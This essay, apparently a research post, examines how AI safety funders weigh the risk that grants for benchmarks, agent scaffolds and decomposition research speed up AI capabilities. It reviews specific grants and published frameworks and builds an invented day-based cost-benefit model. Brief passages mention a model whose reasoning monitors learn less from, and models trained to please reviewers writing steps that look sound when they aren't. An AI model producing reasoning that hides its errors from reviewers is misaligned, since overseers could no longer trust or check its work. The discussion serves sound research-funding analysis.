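It also tried to avoid funding capability research. It excluded proposals to design better agents and named ReAct as an example of work it would not fund. In the slides for a webinar that month, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the presenter added that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing their benchmarks.

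Open Philanthropy made one exception, which let applicants improve an agent's design incidentally while measuring how well current agents did on the new test. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, said in the webinar that researchers often need to do some work to build a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but that he expected most of the work to go into measurement. The exception is reasonable, since a model can score tens of points lower in a poor scaffold and so look safer than it is. But Open Philanthropy didn't publish a limit on how much agent-building counted as incidental.

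Critics later picked out two of the grants:

- Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of agents on software engineering, led by Karthik Narasimhan.
- Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants, led by Graham Neubig.

Both researchers also build agents. Narasimhan says one of his goals is to develop autonomous systems, and he had co-written the ReAct paper. Neubig co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. The person who raised the issue on a public forum argued that Open Philanthropy was funding people who were advancing capabilities. A commenter claimed that the Carnegie Mellon grant directly funded OpenDevin and asked for more transparency.

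Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't support the claim of direct funding, because the money was for a benchmark. But a grant can help an agent project indirectly, for example by supporting students who work on both the benchmark and the agent, or by giving the agent's developers a better way to find its weaknesses.

Owen Cotton-Barratt answered the criticism by arguing that it can be good to fund someone's useful work even if their other work is harmful. The main dangers, he said, are that the money subsidises the harmful work or that an interest in such work is a sign of poor judgement. He thought benchmarks carried unusually little of this risk, because a funder can easily tell whether the researchers delivered a good one, and that the grant might even draw their attention away from building agents. He also considered "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, because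 he thought it included some of the best things people could do and some of the worst.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that a benchmark can speed up research by giving developers something to aim at, and he thought this might matter more as AI gets closer to having major effects. But he expected developers to have other, comparably good benchmarks anyway. He thought a test that helped the wider world understand AI was less likely to exist without the grant.

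This argument works only if the two kinds of benchmark are really different. Open Philanthropy wanted realistic, difficult tasks with partial credit and a gradual range of difficulty, so that scores would rise smoothly and give early warning. Companies that train agents on outcomes want many of the same features, because a model learns little from tasks it always fails. So the features that made these benchmarks useful for early warning probably also made them useful as training targets.

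Cotton-Barratt wasn't especially enthusiastic about the grants. He suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming, and the amounts seemed somewhat high to him compared with the researchers' salaries, though normal for academic grants. Another commenter valued the grants mainly as a way to draw academics into AI safety. This commenter guessed that the grants, at roughly $1.5 million, would probably not be worth the cost if they led to only one extra person working on AI safety a year later, but almost certainly would be if they led to ten.

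The Carnegie Mellon grant appears to have funded TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Neubig's group released in December 2024 under a title that repeats the wording of the call. It simulates a software company where agents do the work of engineers, managers and finance staff. The researchers tested models in OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin. The benchmark therefore gave OpenHands's developers a detailed list of tasks their agent couldn't yet do, much as the critics had feared. Other developers and the public could see the same results, however.

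It is less clear what the Princeton grant produced. Narasimhan's group had released SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs, shortly before the call opened. The group later released an agent called SWE-agent and new versions of the test. Open Philanthropy doesn't mention any of these by name in its description of the grant.

Other grants from the same call have a clearer safety benefit. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, published in early 2025 by Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), reports that several of the funded benchmarks had already helped evaluators test advanced models before release. The British and American AI safety institutes used two of them, on biology research and cybersecurity, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that evaluators wanted the tests, but weaker evidence against Soares's objection, because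 it doesn't show that anyone delayed a release or added a safeguard in response to the scores.

### Narrower calls since 2025

That 2025 document was a new call for tests of AI capabilities, and its rules were narrower. Open Philanthropy now preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems, to tests of general skills that might lead to them, such as writing code. Applicants who proposed a test of some other ability had to describe a specific route to catastrophe and show that the ability was necessary for it. These rules should reduce spillover, since a test of cyberattacks is less useful than a test of general skills to a company that wants a better office assistant. But the list of dangerous abilities also included automated AI research, which AI companies very much want to improve.

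The call had no paragraph like the earlier one on acceleration, though it invited guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers. Open Philanthropy also offered to fund research on how much scaffolds and other additions improve a model. Such research helps evaluators judge how dangerous a model could become after release, but it could also show developers which additions are worth using.

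In 2018 Open Philanthropy paid Ought to study task decomposition as a way for people to oversee AI. By 2025 it was treating decomposition as part of what makes an agent dangerous, and it wanted difficult tests in which a model had to find the necessary subtasks, work out how they fit together and complete them without supervision.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked for scaffolds more directly. Its call, which had closed by early 2025, was titled *Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding*, whereas under Open Philanthropy's 2023 rules better agents could only be a by-product. The institute has good reason to want strong scaffolds because it needs to know the worst a model can do. How far this work spreads depends largely on whether the institute keeps the scaffolds private.

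Open Philanthropy's separate *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, still reflected Ought's original hope. It offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. One area was "externalizing reasoning", which meant finding ways to train a small model that is weak when it answers immediately but much stronger when it writes out long chains of thought. Another was designing models that do more of their reasoning in ordinary language. These models didn't have to perform as well as mainstream ones, but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding work on them.

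Dropping the demand for competitive performance makes both spillover and the safety benefit less likely, because companies have little reason to copy a worse model. Ought had instead tried to make readable systems good enough to compete.

### A 2026 call for automated decomposition

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, contains the clearest recent statement about spillover from decomposition. It offered $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and sound reasoning. One example was a tool that splits a vague question, such as what the overall effect of a policy will be, into subquestions about things people can measure and forecast. Coefficient Giving considered this especially important for catastrophic risks, where feedback is rare or comes too late.

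It said that it had seriously considered whether the projects might speed up AI, for instance by producing useful training data, and gave these reasons for thinking they would do more good than harm:

- The amount of money was fairly modest.
- The projects would focus on particular uses of AI, not on basic improvements to models.
- Tools that help models organise and express knowledge accurately should also make them more transparent and better at judging their own confidence.
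- The call avoided rewarding work on agentic or deceptive abilities.

Ought's record gives these reasons some support. Ought received less money than this call offered, concentrated on a particular use, and seems to have had little spillover. But WebGPT suggests that a project's purpose is an unreliable guide to its risk, since it was built to answer questions and is still the most plausible case of safety research speeding up agents. The rule against agentic abilities might have excluded WebGPT, but Coefficient Giving's own examples included "fact-tracers", which would search for the source of a claim and then follow that source to earlier ones. A developer would probably build such a tool as an agent loop.

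Coefficient Giving also expected AI forecasters to improve quickly without special effort, and possibly to match the best human forecasters before 2030. If that is right, its grants would make this happen only slightly sooner. The benefits would also be small unless the grants paid for something companies wouldn't otherwise build, which Coefficient Giving said it aimed to do.

On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. It gave no reason in the announcement.

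### Relying on the judgement of grantmakers

Smaller funders have generally relied more on the people who choose the grants than on written rules. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, was unusually open about spillover in 2023. A potential donor told the fund's managers that a donation of $300,000 to $400,000 would have gone out that day if not for the suspicion that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. One manager replied that neither he nor anyone else could honestly promise that a donation would do more good than harm.

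He thought the fund's managers were more careful about spillover than most large funders with similar goals. But he admitted that they hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to name the ten worst, though they were working on it. He also worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could cancel out the benefits of all the good ones. Making many grants wouldn't reliably average out the risk, since the same mistaken belief might lie behind a large share of them.

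Another manager, who worked at ARC Evals, was less worried about side effects. He argued that when people from the AI safety community had advanced capabilities, they had nearly always done so on purpose. The main exception he saw was applied research on training models with human feedback. He guessed that research is about ten times as effective at what it aims to do as at what it does by accident.

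He also pointed out that turning down a grant can advance capabilities. Some safety researchers who fail to get independent funding take jobs at AI companies, and he knew of people interviewing for capability teams because they wanted stable jobs close to safety research. A funder who rejects a project over possible spillover should consider what the applicant will do next.

The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its outgoing head explains that the managers have other work they consider more valuable, and that some of their favourite grants were legally complicated. Spillover is not among the reasons. The managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka. This gives Habryka, who generally favours slowing AI down, a larger role, but donors on the platform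 choose whose judgement to follow, so his view won't necessarily decide the grants.

The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the fund's founders expect most grants to achieve little and hope that a few great successes will make up for the others. They don't discuss whether a few grants could do great harm, which worried the earlier manager. They plan to publish quarterly reports that explain a selection of grants and assess their impact, which may help outsiders notice spillover sooner.

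The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises much larger rounds, paid for mainly by the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. For 2025 it planned to distribute $10–20 million, and for 2026 it expects to distribute $20–40 million. A changing group of recommenders assesses applications in light of Tallinn's stated priorities. According to its general guidance from March 2026, the fund relies on the recommenders' judgement and usually doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, though the organisation that pays the grant may ask for reports.

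This approach lets recommenders weigh spillover case by case, but gives them little chance to learn whether they judged it correctly. The fund may also require companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to make stricter commitments to open-source development, so that its grants comply with American charity law. This could increase the risk, because if one of those companies found a better way to build agents, its commitment would make the method easier for everyone else to copy.

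## How should a funder count the spillover in a grant decision?

A funder should estimate how many days earlier a grant makes dangerous AI arrive, then compare the harm from that speedup with the grant's safety benefit, using the same unit for both. In the invented example below, one grant's spillover does about as much harm as losing eleven days of one safety researcher's work. The estimated safety benefit is the only input that can make the result negative by itself. Three published approaches help a funder judge that benefit, but none estimates how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive.

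### Does it improve safety more than capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that safety research should improve safety relative to general capability. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal, such as noticing unusual inputs, and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on a standard test. A method passes if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can aim for almost no effect on capability. Their reason for the rule is that a smarter system may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage.

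Some decomposition research easily passes this rule. In DeepMind's experiment, learning from human-written steps made the reasoning sounder with little change in accuracy. Answering subquestions in separate contexts did even better by this rule when compared with ordinary chain of thought, because it raised faithfulness and lowered accuracy. Compared with writing no reasoning, it also raised accuracy, so how well it does by the rule depends partly on the baseline.

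Ought's pipelines do worse. Their main measured gains were in accuracy, which can't show whether a person who reads the steps catches more mistakes.

The rule can mislead because a ratio leaves out the absolute numbers. One forum commenter, defending a training programme for safety researchers, imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If the programme sends 500 people into each field, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But there are also 5% more capabilities researchers, and the ratio doesn't show whether the extra safety work makes up for that.

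A laboratory test also can't show whether other researchers would otherwise have found the method next week or in ten years, a difference that matters a great deal to a funder.

Critics have mostly attacked the cautious version of the rule. Supporters had listed honesty as a topic with no spillover so far, but one critic pointed out that confident falsehoods are a major obstacle to selling AI systems, so companies would gain a lot from a fix. Another compared the rule to asking renewable energy researchers to prove that their work emits no carbon.

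In reply to people who say they must advance capabilities to study safety, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many important safety problems don't require it, and that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities. This is a good reason to look at other grants before funding a risky one, but it doesn't show that the other grants would be as useful.

### Does the safety test measure anything new?

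Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this concern into a statistical test. Hendrycks and Mazeika are both among the co-authors. The test checks whether a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is:

1. Run many models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Combine the results into one capability score per model, with weights that capture as much of the difference between models as possible.
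2. Run the same models on the safety benchmark.
3. Calculate how closely the two rankings agree. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

Ren and colleagues applied this to two question sets used in research on *scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and it was the original aim of factored cognition. The correlation with capability was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. They concluded that many oversight methods are general capability research under another name. They also complained that people now use "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback that improves mathematics scores.

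This is a fair warning about any proposal for safety research that reports only accuracy. Ren and colleagues say grant applications contribute to the problem, because researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a funder pays for safety. Reputation also contributes, since people tend to count whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

However, the result is about the questions, not the methods researchers test on them. In a typical oversight experiment, a strong model answers a hard question and a weaker judge tries to tell whether the answer is right. A method's value depends on how much it helps the judge. Hard questions are useful for testing this because weak models get them wrong.

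Ren and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One such measure, the Brier score, may be informative when researchers compare methods on a single model. Across models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so it mostly shows which model is better. Another calibration measure has a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues would rather use a measure that separates calibration from accuracy than ask researchers to keep the model fixed, because later researchers often ignore such norms.

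The 40% threshold is also imprecise because Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models for their main results. With that sample, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 70%. That range assumes the models were unrelated, but several came from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

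A funder could apply this approach more usefully to *checkability*, meaning how easily a person or a trusted program can find errors in an AI system's work. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor, but monitors can learn less from its reasoning. If the same were true across many models, checkability would correlate negatively with capability. Ren and colleagues found such a negative correlation (−66.8%) for a measure of whether models avoid repeating a user's preferred answer. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by default. Their approach therefore counts against funding more accurate pipelines, but it could support funding better ways to check them.

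### Does it replace something more dangerous?

Differential technology development means trying to influence which technologies arrive first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and philanthropists could delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. They model this on climate policy, where support for solar power helped make a cleaner alternative to fossil fuels cheap.

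Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts the relevant technologies into four groups:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful.
- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the risky technology.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

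Decomposition could belong to at least three of these groups. A readable pipeline is a substitute if a company uses it instead of a larger model that nobody can inspect. A display that helps people find errors in an agent's work is a safety technology. A scaffold that makes the company's largest model more capable increases risk.

Christiano's case for agents assumed they would substitute for larger models. Companies have mostly used scaffolds with powerful models instead, so a funder shouldn't assume that a better scaffold will substitute for a larger model.

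Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper with Sandbrink, discusses the approach in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. He thinks it works well for technologies with predictable direct effects but badly for general-purpose technologies, because they have so many uses. One of his examples of failed foresight involves the work of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to help build a stealth bomber. A general method for splitting up tasks is at least as hard to classify in advance.

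Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is clear enough to guide funding. He found that thoughtful people confidently put the same technology in opposite groups. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, but a country that has one may be more willing to attack first. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "differential technological development", Nick Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would classify it that way now. He recommends repeated, independent evaluations from a range of sources.

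Sandbrink and colleagues have become more modest about the idea. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called it a principle of responsible innovation. In a later revision, they called it "one lens" for generating options that then need wider assessment. They had also changed the name by the time the paper appeared in a journal, as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

People have since applied similar reasoning to AI abilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum post, discusses whether to speed up abilities that could help with safety, such as reasoning about philosophy. The main objection it raises is that whatever holds back safety research often holds back capabilities research too. A tool that breaks a vague question into precise ones could help a philosopher, but also someone designing a better training method.

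### An estimate in days

The published approaches can all be useful for judging what kind of work a grant supports. To find out how much harm it might do, a funder has to multiply four estimates:

days earlier × share of progress × programme's credit × grant's share.

*Days earlier* is how many days sooner a technique arrived because of all the contributors the funder is considering. *Share of progress* is the fraction of overall progress towards dangerous AI that depends on that technique. The *programme's credit* is the part of the speedup that the research programme caused, and the *grant's share* is the part of the programme that the grant paid for.

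The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a technique arrives 60 days early and accounts for 5% of progress. Dangerous AI then arrives three days sooner. If the programme deserves 10% of the credit, it is responsible for 0.3 days. A grant that paid for a tenth of the programme is responsible for 0.03 days, or about 43 minutes.

The funder then multiplies the 0.03 days lost by the net loss per day, which allows for later progress being slower and later time being more valuable. If people regain a quarter of the lost time and later days are worth twice as much, the net loss per day is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The grant's spillover is therefore a net loss of 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 days.

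The safety benefit has to be measured in days too. Suppose 730 people work on AI safety, so the field does two person-years of work each calendar day. A grant that pays two people of average productivity for a year then buys one day of the field's work. If they are half as productive as average, and 80% of their work would have happened without the grant, the benefit falls to 0.1 days.

The net gain is 0.1 − 0.015 = 0.085 days. In this example, the spillover cancels out only eleven days (0.03 years) of one average researcher's work.

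The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. A positive result means the grant does more good than harm.

| Input | Low, central and high values | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days earlier | 14, 60, 365 | +0.097 | +0.009 |
| Share of progress | 1%, 5%, 20% | +0.097 | +0.040 |
| Programme's credit | 0%, 10%, 50% | +0.100 | +0.025 |
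| Grant's share | 5%, 10%, 20% | +0.093 | +0.070 |
| Net cost of a day | −0.8, 0.5, 1.5 | +0.124 | +0.055 |
| Safety benefit in days | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.015 | +0.485 |

The safety benefit is the only estimate that, changed by itself, determines whether the grant is worthwhile. Changing the estimated net harm of a day can turn the spillover from a harm into a benefit, but with these numbers the grant is worthwhile either way. Two pessimistic values together can still make the grant harmful. If the technique arrived a year early and the programme deserved half the credit, the grant would do a net harm of about 0.36 days.

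The share of progress is probably the hardest of the first four inputs to estimate. It is large if other work can't continue without the technique, and small if developers can get the same improvement by training a bigger model. The scaffold measurements described earlier aren't enough to estimate it, because they only measure how much scores improve on particular tasks.

A funder must also avoid discounting the programme's credit twice. The earlier estimate that Ought's tools brought agent scaffolds forward by a few weeks at most already covers only Ought's own effect, so a funder who uses it should set the programme's credit at 100%. Three weeks at a 5% share of progress is about one day for the whole programme. With the other central values, the loss from a grant that paid for a tenth of the programme would be about 0.05 days, half of the assumed safety benefit.

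### What the estimate leaves out

The conversion into days assumes that extra researchers can make up for lost time. One forum critic argued that they often can't. In the critic's simplified example, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are hired.

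If projects like this are the constraint, a lost calendar day is worth much more than a day of the field's ordinary work. In the worked example, the grant becomes harmful if a lost day is worth more than about seven days of that work. Someone who thinks AI safety depends on the slowest projects should therefore reject many grants that look good in the table.

Safety research can also do harm without making AI more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that nobody could sell profitably because it occasionally kills babies. Research that fixes the obvious failures could make such a robot marketable while leaving a rarer and much worse danger in place. Similarly, if better displays help companies remove the errors that make agents unreliable, those companies may deploy agents sooner. The formula for spillover doesn't include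 this effect, so a funder should subtract it from the safety benefit.

### Common accounting errors

The average spillover from past grants is probably a poor guide to the spillover from a new one. It may mostly reflect one unusual project, such as WebGPT, and conditions have changed since companies began spending heavily on agents. Companies would probably now find an improvement sooner without the grant, so the grant would bring it forward by fewer days. But clawback is probably lower too, which raises the net harm of each day.

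Suppose a new grant brings a technique forward by 10 days instead of 60, and people regain none of the lost time. If the technique accounts for 5% of progress, the loss is 0.005 days, a third of the loss in the original example. If it accounts for 20% because agents now do much of the research, the loss is 0.02 days, which is more than in the original example. A funder would need a new estimate to know which figure is right.

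Another error is to excuse the harm as inevitable while claiming full credit for the benefit. If chain of thought would have appeared anyway, for example, so would most of the readable reasoning that monitors use. In the worked example, 80% of the work would have happened anyway, so claiming full credit overstates the safety benefit by a factor of five.

A funder can sometimes justify different treatment. Companies have a stronger reason to build a more capable agent than to test whether outsiders can catch its mistakes, so a grant may speed up the agent by a week and the test by years. But the funder needs evidence for both estimates.

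Suppose a research tool saves every researcher 1% of their time, in a world with 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. Both fields work 1% faster, which saves ten person-years a year in safety and 100 in capabilities. People often count the time saved in only one field, so a supporter might mention only the ten and a critic only the 100. Comparing the two totals is also misleading, because the difference comes entirely from the sizes of the fields.

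If progress in capabilities depended entirely on researchers' time, dangerous AI would arrive about 1% sooner, and the safety field would have done about as much work by then as it would have without the tool. If half of that progress depends on computing power, which the tool doesn't increase, dangerous AI arrives only about 0.5% sooner, and the safety field gets more done before then than it would have without the tool. The result also depends on whether the tool is equally useful to safety and capabilities researchers.

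Even when a funder estimates a grant's benefit and harm correctly, the money might do more good elsewhere. A grant with a benefit of 0.1 days and a spillover harm of 0.015 days is worse than one with a benefit of 0.09 days and no spillover. Choosing by the ratio of benefit to harm doesn't solve this, because it favors a harmless grant that achieves almost nothing over one with a benefit of one day and a harm of 0.1 days, which does far more good.

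### Conditions that could improve a grant

The most useful grant condition is probably to judge a project by how well people can check the AI system's work. A funder could ask researchers to plant errors in an agent's steps, keep the model fixed, and measure how many errors reviewers find in an hour. The researchers would also report the agent's accuracy, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, but the grant wouldn't reward improving it. This should raise the safety benefit, the input that matters most in the example. It should also reduce spillover, because companies have less reason to copy a method that makes agents easier to check but no better at their tasks.

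This condition can still help even though agents are already common. Sandbrink and colleagues think changing the order of developments can be worthwhile even late in the spread of a harmful technology. But a funder should check that the measure stays valid. If researchers train a model to score well with reviewers, it may learn to write steps that look sound even when they aren't, and reviewers will then miss more of its real errors.

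**Limiting the release of tools.** Keeping code private stops other developers from getting a technique early, but only until one of them finds it independently. If they are two weeks behind, secrecy can prevent at most two weeks of acceleration. Sandberg found that bans on technology tend to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and many people want it, which is true of most agent software. In the 1990s, the American government failed to stop advanced encryption from spreading, partly because code was easy to copy.

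Secrecy also reduces the safety benefit if other researchers can't use the tool or check the results. Christiano's wild guess in 2023 was that sharing information about what AI systems can do brings five to ten times as much benefit as harm from acceleration. He included some details of agent design, but only small improvements that are hard to separate from the test results. A sensible compromise is to publish how well people caught errors and any display that helped them, and to hold back general improvements to the agent when the findings don't depend on them.

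Staged payments limit how much a funder spends before finding out who uses the work. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of a net benefit of 0.1 days and a 20% chance of a net harm of 0.3 days, so its expected value is 0.02 days. If the funder can recognise the bad case and stop after a quarter of the harm has happened, the expected value rises to 0.065 days.

Staging the payments works only if the funder decides in advance what would end them, such as finding that most users are building commercial agents. It would also be wise for somebody independent to make that judgement, as Nielsen recommends. Staging does very little if the first prototype reveals the main idea, because other developers can still use it after the funding stops.

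### The case for refusing all such grants

Some people would rather refuse any grant with a real chance of advancing capabilities than trust a calculation like this. The critic who gave the example of 25-year projects thinks most research that people defend as helping safety more than capabilities does more harm than good.

The best argument for refusal is that the errors multiply. If each of the first four inputs is three times too low, the spillover estimate is 81 times too low. The harm in the worked example is then about 1.2 days, twelve times the safety benefit. The inputs often come from applicants who want the money or funders who already like the project. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse when several funders judge separately. If the grant does bring dangerous AI forward, nobody can undo it.

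But the decision depends on how likely such a large error is. If there is a 5% chance that the spillover estimate is 81 times too low, and it is otherwise right, the expected harm is about 0.075 days, still less than the benefit of 0.1 days. Refusing the grant is better if that chance exceeds about 7%. A funder who thinks an error this large is fairly likely has good reason to refuse, unless they think the safety benefit could be just as badly underestimated.

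Refusing grants also has downsides. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that precautionary decisions should consider benefits and available alternatives, not only whether to allow something. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that institutions sometimes use the label "dual use", meaning research that could help or harm, to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis. It argues that this protects institutions more than researchers or the public. A funder that refuses every risky grant can avoid blame for spillover, but safety research may lose useful work, and companies will keep improving their agents anyway.

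Sandberg also points out that having many independent funders helps when a project is good, because only one of them has to recognise its value. They lose that advantage if they all refuse projects under the same rule. They would still have to decide which projects the rule covers, and Nielsen's examples suggest they would often disagree.

A funder could avoid much of this difficulty by ruling out only projects whose main product is a more capable general agent. Companies already pay for that work, so a grant would probably add little to safety. The funder would still consider projects that test whether people can find an agent's mistakes, estimating their spillover and comparing them with the next-best grant.
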